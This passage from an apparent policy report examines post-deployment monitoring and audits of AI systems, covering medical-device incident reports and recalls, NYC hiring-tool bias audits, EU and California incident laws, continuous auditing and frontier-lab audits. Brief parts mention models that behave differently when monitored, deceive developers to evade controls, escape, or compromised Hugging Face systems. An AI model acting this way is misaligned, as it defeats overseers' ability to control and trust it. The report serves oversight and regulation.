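The reports contain little that would help an investigator. None gave the location of the event, and 32 percent omitted the date, compared with 22 percent of reports on medical devices in general. Both reports of a death involved the glucose monitor, and there was no indication in either case that the device was responsible. In another case, the maker reported an injury after a heart scan analysis missed a patient's disease, but after investigating, it blamed a human analyst rather than the software.

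Better forms would fix some of this, but a system built around single events would still be poorly suited to detecting drift. Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients with sepsis a year and the predictor's sensitivity falls from 80 to 70 percent. The predictor then misses 60 patients a year instead of 40. Nobody can identify the 20 additional patients, because each of the 60 looks like one of the misses that the regulator accepted when it approved the product. Even if the hospital reported all 60, the regulator could not detect the decline without knowing how many patients had sepsis.

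Babic and colleagues note that individual cases may not reveal errors in predicted probabilities. If a device gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have worked perfectly. If it gives 100 patients an 80 percent chance and only 30 have the disease, it is overestimating the risk, but no individual case shows this. Afdideh and colleagues add that gradual degradation is not a reportable event, although the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026.

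Babic and colleagues suggest that makers report every three months on their product's performance and on significant changes to its training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use it. They accept that a maker may not know when the patient population has changed. EU medical device law is a partial precedent. It requires makers to report individual serious incidents and any statistically significant increase in certain less serious ones, but this reporting still depends on somebody recognising and counting the incidents.

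### What recalls show

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a report, because the maker has decided to correct or remove the product. Three studies have matched the FDA's list of AI devices with its recall records:

- Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, took a cross-section of devices in November 2024.
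- Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, compared what makers disclosed before sale with later reports and recalls.
- Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, modelled the time from authorisation to recall, and also searched safety notices from 18 European countries.

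| Study | Devices | Devices with a recall | Other finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 43% of 182 recall events came within a year of clearance |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 26 of the 40 had no adverse-event report |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Median time to recall was 458 days; 22 of the 43 had no matched report or safety notice |

The three lists overlap heavily, so the studies do not confirm one another independently. They probably report different recall rates because they covered different dates and matched devices to records in different ways.

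Lee and colleagues found that the share of AI device recalls that came in the first year was about double the share for all devices that reached the market by the same route. Part of the difference could arise because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. The survival analysis, which allows for this, still shows an early peak, with about 3.4 percent of devices recalled in the first year, roughly 1.6 percent a year over the next two years and 0.9 percent a year over the two after that.

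This pattern fits faults present at launch better than it fits gradual decline, but a reporting system that cannot detect gradual decline would produce the same pattern.

Many of the recalls also had nothing to do with a model's accuracy. Lin and colleagues list a cracked probe handle, a faulty locking mechanism and software that could display the wrong patient's scans. Only a few of the recalls they describe, such as one for low sensitivity, appear to involve poor predictions by a model. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1 percent of products that combine software with hardware but only 2.1 percent of standalone software. Standalone software may be safer, or its makers may correct faults through updates instead of recalls. Lee and colleagues left out updates that makers had not labelled as recalls.

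Evidence is mixed on whether better testing before sale prevents recalls. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren and colleagues estimated that devices missing information about clinical studies had a 39 percent higher recall rate, but the uncertainty range runs from 16 percent lower to about 3.5 times as high.

In Lin and colleagues' data, makers recalled 39 percent of the devices that had an adverse-event report and 4 percent of the rest. But a regulator relying on these reports alone would have missed 26 of the 40 recalled devices. The makers presumably learned of those faults in some other way, such as through internal testing or a complaint that did not meet the threshold for a report.

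### Why few reports do not prove safety

A fault reaches the regulator only if someone notices it, attributes it to the software and reports it. Suppose a diagnostic program makes 1,000 harmful errors a year. If staff notice 20 percent of them, attribute a quarter of those to the software and report one in five of the errors they attribute to it, the regulator gets ten reports. Another program might make only 100 harmful errors but generate 50 reports, five times as many, because its users notice and report half of them. A regulator that compared the number of reports would wrongly conclude that the second program was less safe.

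Babic and colleagues describe a remote patient-monitoring platform that had only two reports. In both cases, an emergency alert had not reached its intended recipients, which could be fatal if it happened again. They also point out that doctors who find a product useless may just ignore it, and nobody has to report that.

The database doesn't record how often hospitals use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it alone. Ten reports could be alarming for a product used 1,000 times and reassuring for one used ten million times, though only if users report most failures. Recalls have the same limitation, and they also depend on the maker having found the fault.

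### The FDA looks for better methods

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked hospitals and companies how they measure the performance of AI devices in use, which data they collect, what triggers a closer evaluation, how they respond when performance declines, and how they balance expert review with automated checks. The agency said that retrospective tests and static benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It mainly wanted to hear about methods that hospitals already use at scale. The request was not guidance and imposed no duties.

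The American Hospital Association agreed that current reporting tools do not account for drift, according to 24x7, a magazine for hospital equipment managers. It asked the FDA to adapt incident reports to problems such as shifts in the patient population, and to concentrate monitoring on higher-risk devices. Its main concern was the burden of monitoring. Small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff to monitor complex AI products, so the association wanted agencies to consider training, technical help and funding. 24x7 gives no estimate of what monitoring would cost.

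In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). It contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance, as Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Device makers might have to monitor both the general-purpose model underneath their product and their own version of it, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026). The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes their advice as widely varying.

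Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This could be sensible if a maker pools confirmed diagnoses from many hospitals, because it could then detect a decline in performance within weeks. It would not be sensible if monitoring meant waiting for reports to reach the FDA's MAUDE database.

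The FDA has not finalised its general advice on monitoring either. A draft quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* says that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". The agency published its draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime in January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 finalising it was still among the priorities for the coming year.

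### Gaps that practitioners describe

Monitoring is also unsettled outside medicine. For the NIST report AI 800-4 of March 2026, Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops, held in April and May 2025, and 87 papers. About 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies took part. The report divides monitoring into six categories, each with its own difficulties:

| Category | What people check | A gap or barrier |
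|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few reliable correct answers to compare outputs with |
| Operations | Whether the service stays consistent | Logs scattered across many servers |
| Human factors | How people use and understand the system | Little research on how people and AI influence each other |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Models that may behave differently when monitored |
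| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Effects on society | Harm too thinly spread for any one person to notice |

Several problems affect all six. Participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring, and some did not know what to do after detecting an anomaly or where to report it. Each public incident database uses its own criteria, and one participant said incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Others mentioned the cost, a shortage of qualified staff and a lack of incentives to report.

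The NIST report collects experts' views and does not measure how common these problems are. For example, human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature. Researchers may have neglected the topic, as Rao and colleagues suggest, but the difference could also reflect who attended.

### Incident laws for the most advanced models

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties concerning rarer and larger harms. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.

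California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such risks by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from one incident.
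- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deception category is the most unusual addition because it applies even if nobody was hurt. A regulator could learn about a dangerous tendency before it causes damage, but only if the developer's own monitoring detects it.

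These laws do not cover most of the failures that matter to a hospital or employer. SB 53 would not have required a report on the sycophantic GPT-4o update, biased shortlisting or a slow decline in accuracy. The reports are also confidential, and the state publishes only anonymised summaries, so a business may never learn that an incident involved the model it uses.

Even serious events at AI companies can fall outside the legal definitions of a reportable incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models compromised systems at Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. The Act has at least two possible gaps. It defines a serious incident by the resulting harm, so a model's escape that does no serious damage might not count. It also excludes research and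 testing before a model goes on the market, which could cover an accident with an unreleased model. In California, an escape without injuries would probably count only if it met the conditions for deception.

Regulators can also ask companies about incidents without waiting for a report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treats such incidents as the first test of whether the EU will enforce its rules.

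### Who pays for monitoring and who gains

Often one organisation pays to look for a fault and another benefits from finding it. Reviewing the 26,500 patient records needed to detect a five-point fall in the sepsis predictor's sensitivity would take about 4,400 hours and cost $265,000 at an assumed $60 an hour. If 50 hospitals shared the work, each would pay $5,300. But if one hospital did all of it and published the result, the other 49 would get the same information free, so each has a reason to wait for another to do it.

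The provider can spread the expense of monitoring across all its customers, which is a good argument for giving it the duty, as Article 72 does. But the provider also has reasons not to look very hard for faults. Finding one may lead to an investigation, a report to the authorities, a recall and lawsuits, and if nobody finds it, the provider loses no money until customers leave or someone is seriously hurt. One participant in the NIST workshops said that monitoring gets built only if customers want it, because otherwise they will not pay for the extra feature.

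Public counts of reports can make this worse. Babic and colleagues suggest that the makers of the two most-reported products may simply have been more diligent about reporting. A hospital that chose the supplier with the fewest reports would then penalise companies for their diligence. Publishing how often hospitals use each product, and how its maker looks for faults, would make the comparison fairer.

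Patients and job applicants gain the most from monitoring but cannot commission it themselves. Regulators can act for them by requiring providers to measure performance on a schedule instead of waiting for complaints. For the sepsis predictor, regulators would also need to require hospitals to share confirmed diagnoses, and pay small hospitals for the work. Otherwise the provider has a duty to monitor performance but depends on data that hospitals have little reason to supply.

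## Can repeated or continuous audits replace one-time certification?

A provider that monitors its own product has reasons not to look too hard for faults, so a regulator may want somebody independent to examine the product again once people are using it. There are four main ways to decide when:

| Design | What prompts a new assessment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring certificate | The certificate reaches its end date | AI Act, Article 44 |
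| Fixed-interval audit | A set period, often a year, has passed | New York City's Local Law 144 |
| Change-triggered audit | The provider makes a material change | The AI Act's substantial-modification rule |
| Continuous assessment | Software takes measurements all the time | Fraunhofer's method, described below |

Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI in products and four years for the Act's listed high-risk uses, which in practice mostly means biometric systems. If the notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem in time. But the body can act only after it discovers the problem, and software that changes every few weeks will change many times over a five-year certificate.

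### How long does an audit stay up to date?

Suppose material changes to a hiring tool arrive at random, every three months on average, and each one ends the validity of the last audit. The rate of change λ is then four a year. The probability that an audit still holds after t years is e^(−λt), and if audits take place every T years, the share of time in which the latest one describes the current system is

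(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

For a yearly audit this is (1 − e^(−4)) / 4, or about 25 percent. The audit accurately describes the system in use for roughly three months on average, and the employer relies on an outdated description for the other nine.

The result improves a great deal if the audited property survives most updates. If only one change in five affects it, λ falls from 4 to 0.8:

| Time between audits | Up to date if every change matters | Up to date if one change in five matters |
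|---|---|---|
| One month | 85% | 97% |
| Three months | 63% | 91% |
| One year | 25% | 69% |
| Five years | 5% | 25% |

The column that applies depends on the claim as well as the system. In Facchini's simulated investment decisions, the preference for elite graduates persisted through every change of model but its size varied, so the finding "favours elite graduates" could stay valid for much longer after a yearly audit than a figure in euros. The employer also can't tell from the audit report whether its findings still hold. On the last day of the year, the chance that a yearly audit still holds is 2 percent in the first column and 45 percent in the second.

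These figures hold only if the auditor publishes the results on the day of the test. If publication takes two months, the 25 percent falls to about 13 percent.

Audits triggered by changes stay current for more of the year than the same number of audits at fixed intervals. Suppose a system undergoes four material changes a year on average and each audit takes a month. If every change triggers an audit, a finished audit describes the current system 72 percent of the time. With four audits a year at fixed intervals, the figure is 45 percent. However, a change can trigger an audit only if someone knows about it. If half the changes go unnoticed, the 72 percent falls to 36 percent.

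A regulator could avoid the gap by requiring the audit before release, but then every material update, including an urgent repair, would wait a month.

### New York City's yearly bias audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

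The audit measures much less than "bias" suggests. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial or ethnic group that the tool advances, and does the same for combinations such as Black women. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with the law.

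In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might, in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each company. They found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, including 11 employers that had posted both.

The study shows why the public cannot tell whether about 95 percent of employers were breaking the law, a situation it calls "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not apply to them.

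Employers may also be publishing mostly favourable results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the students' collection were below 0.8. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market score below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a low ratio, because it could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination under other laws.

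*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found less favorable results in a larger collection of 116 audits, drawn from 44 reports published up to November 2024. Fifty-three percent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, which does not contradict the earlier figure because a single audit contains many ratios. The paper also found that one set of audits used applicant scores from a random-number generator, and that others pooled data from several employers. The law allows pooling, so an employer could post an audit containing little or nothing about its own decisions.

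In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race. Suppose 50 people of unknown sex applied in the example above. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.53. If all 50 advanced instead, the women's rate would be higher than the men's. Under such an extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the share was 28 percent.

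### Which of these faults would more frequent audits fix?

Some problems do concern timing. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. Employers or auditors often overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. Without version numbers, readers could not tell whether a changed ratio reflected a different tool or different applicants.

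*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law also lets an auditor leave out certain periods of historical data if the report discloses this. If the tool changes every three months, even an audit that includes the whole year averages its impact ratio over about four or five versions. If the latest version is much worse than the others, the average will partly hide it.

Other problems concern scope, and auditing every month would not fix them. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't test whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Employers also decide whether the law covers them.

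Enforcement is a separate weakness. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the work of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. It also reports that 75 percent of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

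Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The department also made little use of the city technology office that was supposed to help it decide which tools the law covers. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, and that automated decisions are among the early priorities.

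New York's experience is therefore weak evidence against yearly audits. The law also had a narrow test, voluntary coverage and little checking, which would probably have undermined audits on any schedule.

### Yearly audits of large online platforms

Unlike New York's audit rule for employers, the EU's Digital Services Act is clear about whom it covers. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and must explain anything it could not judge. The first reports appeared in late 2024.

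These audits cover recommender systems, the software that decides which posts, videos or products each user sees. A platform may change its recommender many times a week and try several versions on different users at once, so there is often no single system for the auditor to test.

Some duties are still easy to audit. The platform must describe the main factors behind its recommendations (Article 27) and offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling the user (Article 38). An auditor can check both directly, and routine updates to the ranking will seldom affect them. The platform must also assess its risks every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks (Article 34), and the auditor can ask for the assessments.

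It is much harder to conclude that the platform has effectively reduced a risk, such as harm to teenagers' mental health (Article 35), because that depends on what the recommender showed them, which may have changed repeatedly during the year. An auditor can instead examine how the company reviews its changes. Suppose the company made 2,000 changes, and the auditor checks a random 60 and finds that all of them were properly reviewed. By the 3/n rule, up to about 5 percent of the changes, or nearly 100, could still have skipped review. A change can also pass internal review and still be harmful. A yearly audit of this kind therefore gives better evidence about the company's procedures than about what its users saw.

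### Fraunhofer's continuous auditing method

One response to a system that keeps changing is to assess it continuously. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, calls its version "continuous auditing based conformity assessment", or CABCA. ETSI, a European standards body, has published a specification for the same method. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* divides the method into two phases. An organisation first builds the monitoring infrastructure, then runs automated assessments throughout the system's life.

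The hardest part is turning a legal requirement into something that software can measure. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes the steps, which for a hiring tool might look like this:

1. **Requirement.** The tool must not discriminate against women.
2. **Risk.** An update could reduce the share of women on the shortlist.
3. **Metric and threshold.** The women's impact ratio over the latest 1,000 applicants must be at least 0.8.
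4. **Evidence.** Software collects the tool's decisions and the applicants' stated sex.
5. **Trigger.** The assessment runs every week, and also after a model update or a sign of drift.
6. **Result.** The software compares the ratio with the threshold and updates the tool's conformity status.

The provider can review the results itself or give an outside auditor access to the reports and evidence through a secure connection. In the version with certificates, an authority uses the reports to decide whether to issue or revoke a certificate. If the provider corrects a fault, the next cycle shows whether the correction worked.

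This would deal with much of the timing problem. A weekly check would reveal a large fall in the women's ratio long before a yearly audit did, and it would not depend on the model's supplier announcing an update. But the provider normally decides what the audit covers, chooses the metrics and runs the infrastructure, so an outside auditor who receives only the resulting measurements can check only what the provider chose to measure.

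Frequent checks also need enough data. Suppose a small employer gets 50 male and 50 female applicants a month, and its tool shortlists both groups at a true rate of 30 percent. By chance alone, one group's impact ratio would fall below 0.8 in about 45 percent of months. With a full year's 1,200 applicants, this would happen about 1 percent of the time. An authority that automatically revoked certificates after one bad month would therefore punish many small employers whose tools treat both groups equally. It could wait for a longer run of bad results, but that would lose some of the speed that makes continuous assessment attractive.

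### Audits of frontier AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the schedule to the speed at which each part of a company changes. Their subject is the developers of the most capable AI systems, and they want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models:

- **Once or twice a year**, auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance, safety culture and the procedure for approving releases.
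- **After a major event**, such as a new model or a serious incident, they would review whether the company had applied its own controls.
- **Continuously**, software would watch the parts that change fastest, including the behaviour of the API and the system's configuration.

A certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how customers access the model. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor reviewed the change. For example, Anthropic's new safety filter for Fable 5 might have prompted a review of such a certificate, although a certificate for the weights alone would have stayed valid.

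Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet agrees on which changes are material. The definition affects how useful the certificate is. If a material change came every three months on average and each review took a month, the certificate would be under review 28 percent of the time. Customers might get used to the warning and ignore it. If fewer changes counted as material, the certificate would look more stable, but it would again cover systems that no auditor had seen.

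They also define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best current practice, an auditor spends weeks or a few months on a system and largely trusts what the company says. At the second, the auditor works mainly from direct evidence and confirms that the company is deploying the model being examined. The third and fourth would require continuous access, and the fourth is meant to withstand even a determined attempt to deceive the auditors. Neither is feasible yet. They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

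Some outside auditing of these companies is about to begin. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made safety promises without dates. On 3 December they agreed with the administration's AI task force that, by 31 December, each would form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same (Faisal (2026), *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors may therefore start work before there are agreed standards to audit against.

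The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Even if companies hire auditors, how much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors may inspect, whether they return after each major release, and whether anyone outside the company sees an unfavourable finding.

### Repeated validation inside banks

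Banks have been checking models repeatedly for much longer, and they do most of the checking themselves. In 2011, US supervisors issued guidance that called for each model to be reviewed at least once a year. In April 2026 they replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, which sets no fixed interval. Under the new guidance, how often a bank validates a model should depend on the model's purpose and methods, and on how often and how much it changes, among other things.

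A bank that uses a model to predict which borrowers will default would normally validate it before first use, which includes examining its design and comparing its predictions with what borrowers did. Afterwards the bank monitors whether changes in its products, clients or market have made the model less reliable, and adjusts or rebuilds it if necessary. The people who challenge the model need enough expertise to understand it, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

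That last condition is missing from most outside audits. A bank's validators can see the model's code and the repayment records, and stay involved for years. A New York bias auditor usually has none of these advantages. Under the guidance, banks should also keep an inventory of their models and consider how they depend on one another, which would help in a case like that of the hospital whose four AI systems passed scores between them. Vendors' models are harder to validate because a bank may not receive the underlying code or data, but under the guidance the bank should still validate them and compare their predictions with outcomes.

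But the guidance has two serious limits as a template for overseeing AI. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. These systems are the hardest to validate once and then leave alone. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two agencies, said the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use them.

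Internal validation probably works better for banks than it would for most companies that sell hiring tools. A bank loses money when its default model is wrong, so it has a reason to look for errors. A hiring vendor loses little when its tool wrongly rejects a good applicant, and it may never find out.

### Cost, independence and what software can measure

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more. Continuous access at the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. Four first-level audits a year would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford but a small hiring vendor could not. The cost objection applies most strongly to repeating the whole audit. After an update that affects only the shortlist, an auditor could rerun the shortlist tests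 and leave the rest until the yearly review.

There may also be too few auditors. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 in New York, and three of them produced more than half of the reports. If each firm can complete 20 audits a year, auditing 1,000 vendors yearly would take 50 firms, and auditing them quarterly would take 200. Requiring that many audits before there are enough qualified auditors would invite superficial work. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme and a public-interest body that checks the auditors.

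Repeated audits can also weaken an auditor's independence. In most of these schemes, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who expects $500,000 a year for ten years has $5 million to lose by upsetting the client, more than one hired for a single audit. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution that found false data from third-party auditors as well as from the companies they inspected. In Gerchick and colleagues' collection, one auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, and none of its published audits recorded a failure. Readers can't tell whether this is because employers don't publish failed audits.

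The Digital Services Act bars auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result and from auditing the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose that, at the third level, someone other than the company should pay for the audit. They also favour waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more auditing, but these safeguards would restrict those organisations too.

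Automation reduces the cost of audits and the need for staff, but it favours measures that are easy to count. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm built to carry out the New York tests. Automating the calculation did not settle which groups to include, which metrics to use or whether the data were reliable. If applicants do not state whether they have a disability, a continuous assessment can report an acceptable impact ratio for women every week without detecting that the tool rejects nearly every disabled applicant.

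Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and protect the tests against gaming, because providers can tune their products to known metrics. An auditor might interview rejected applicants, or test the tool with pairs of résumés that differ only in a mention of disability. This work takes time and judgement, so nobody will do it every week. It makes more sense to run automated checks continuously, call in an auditor when they detect a change, and also keep a yearly audit for faults that nobody thought to measure.
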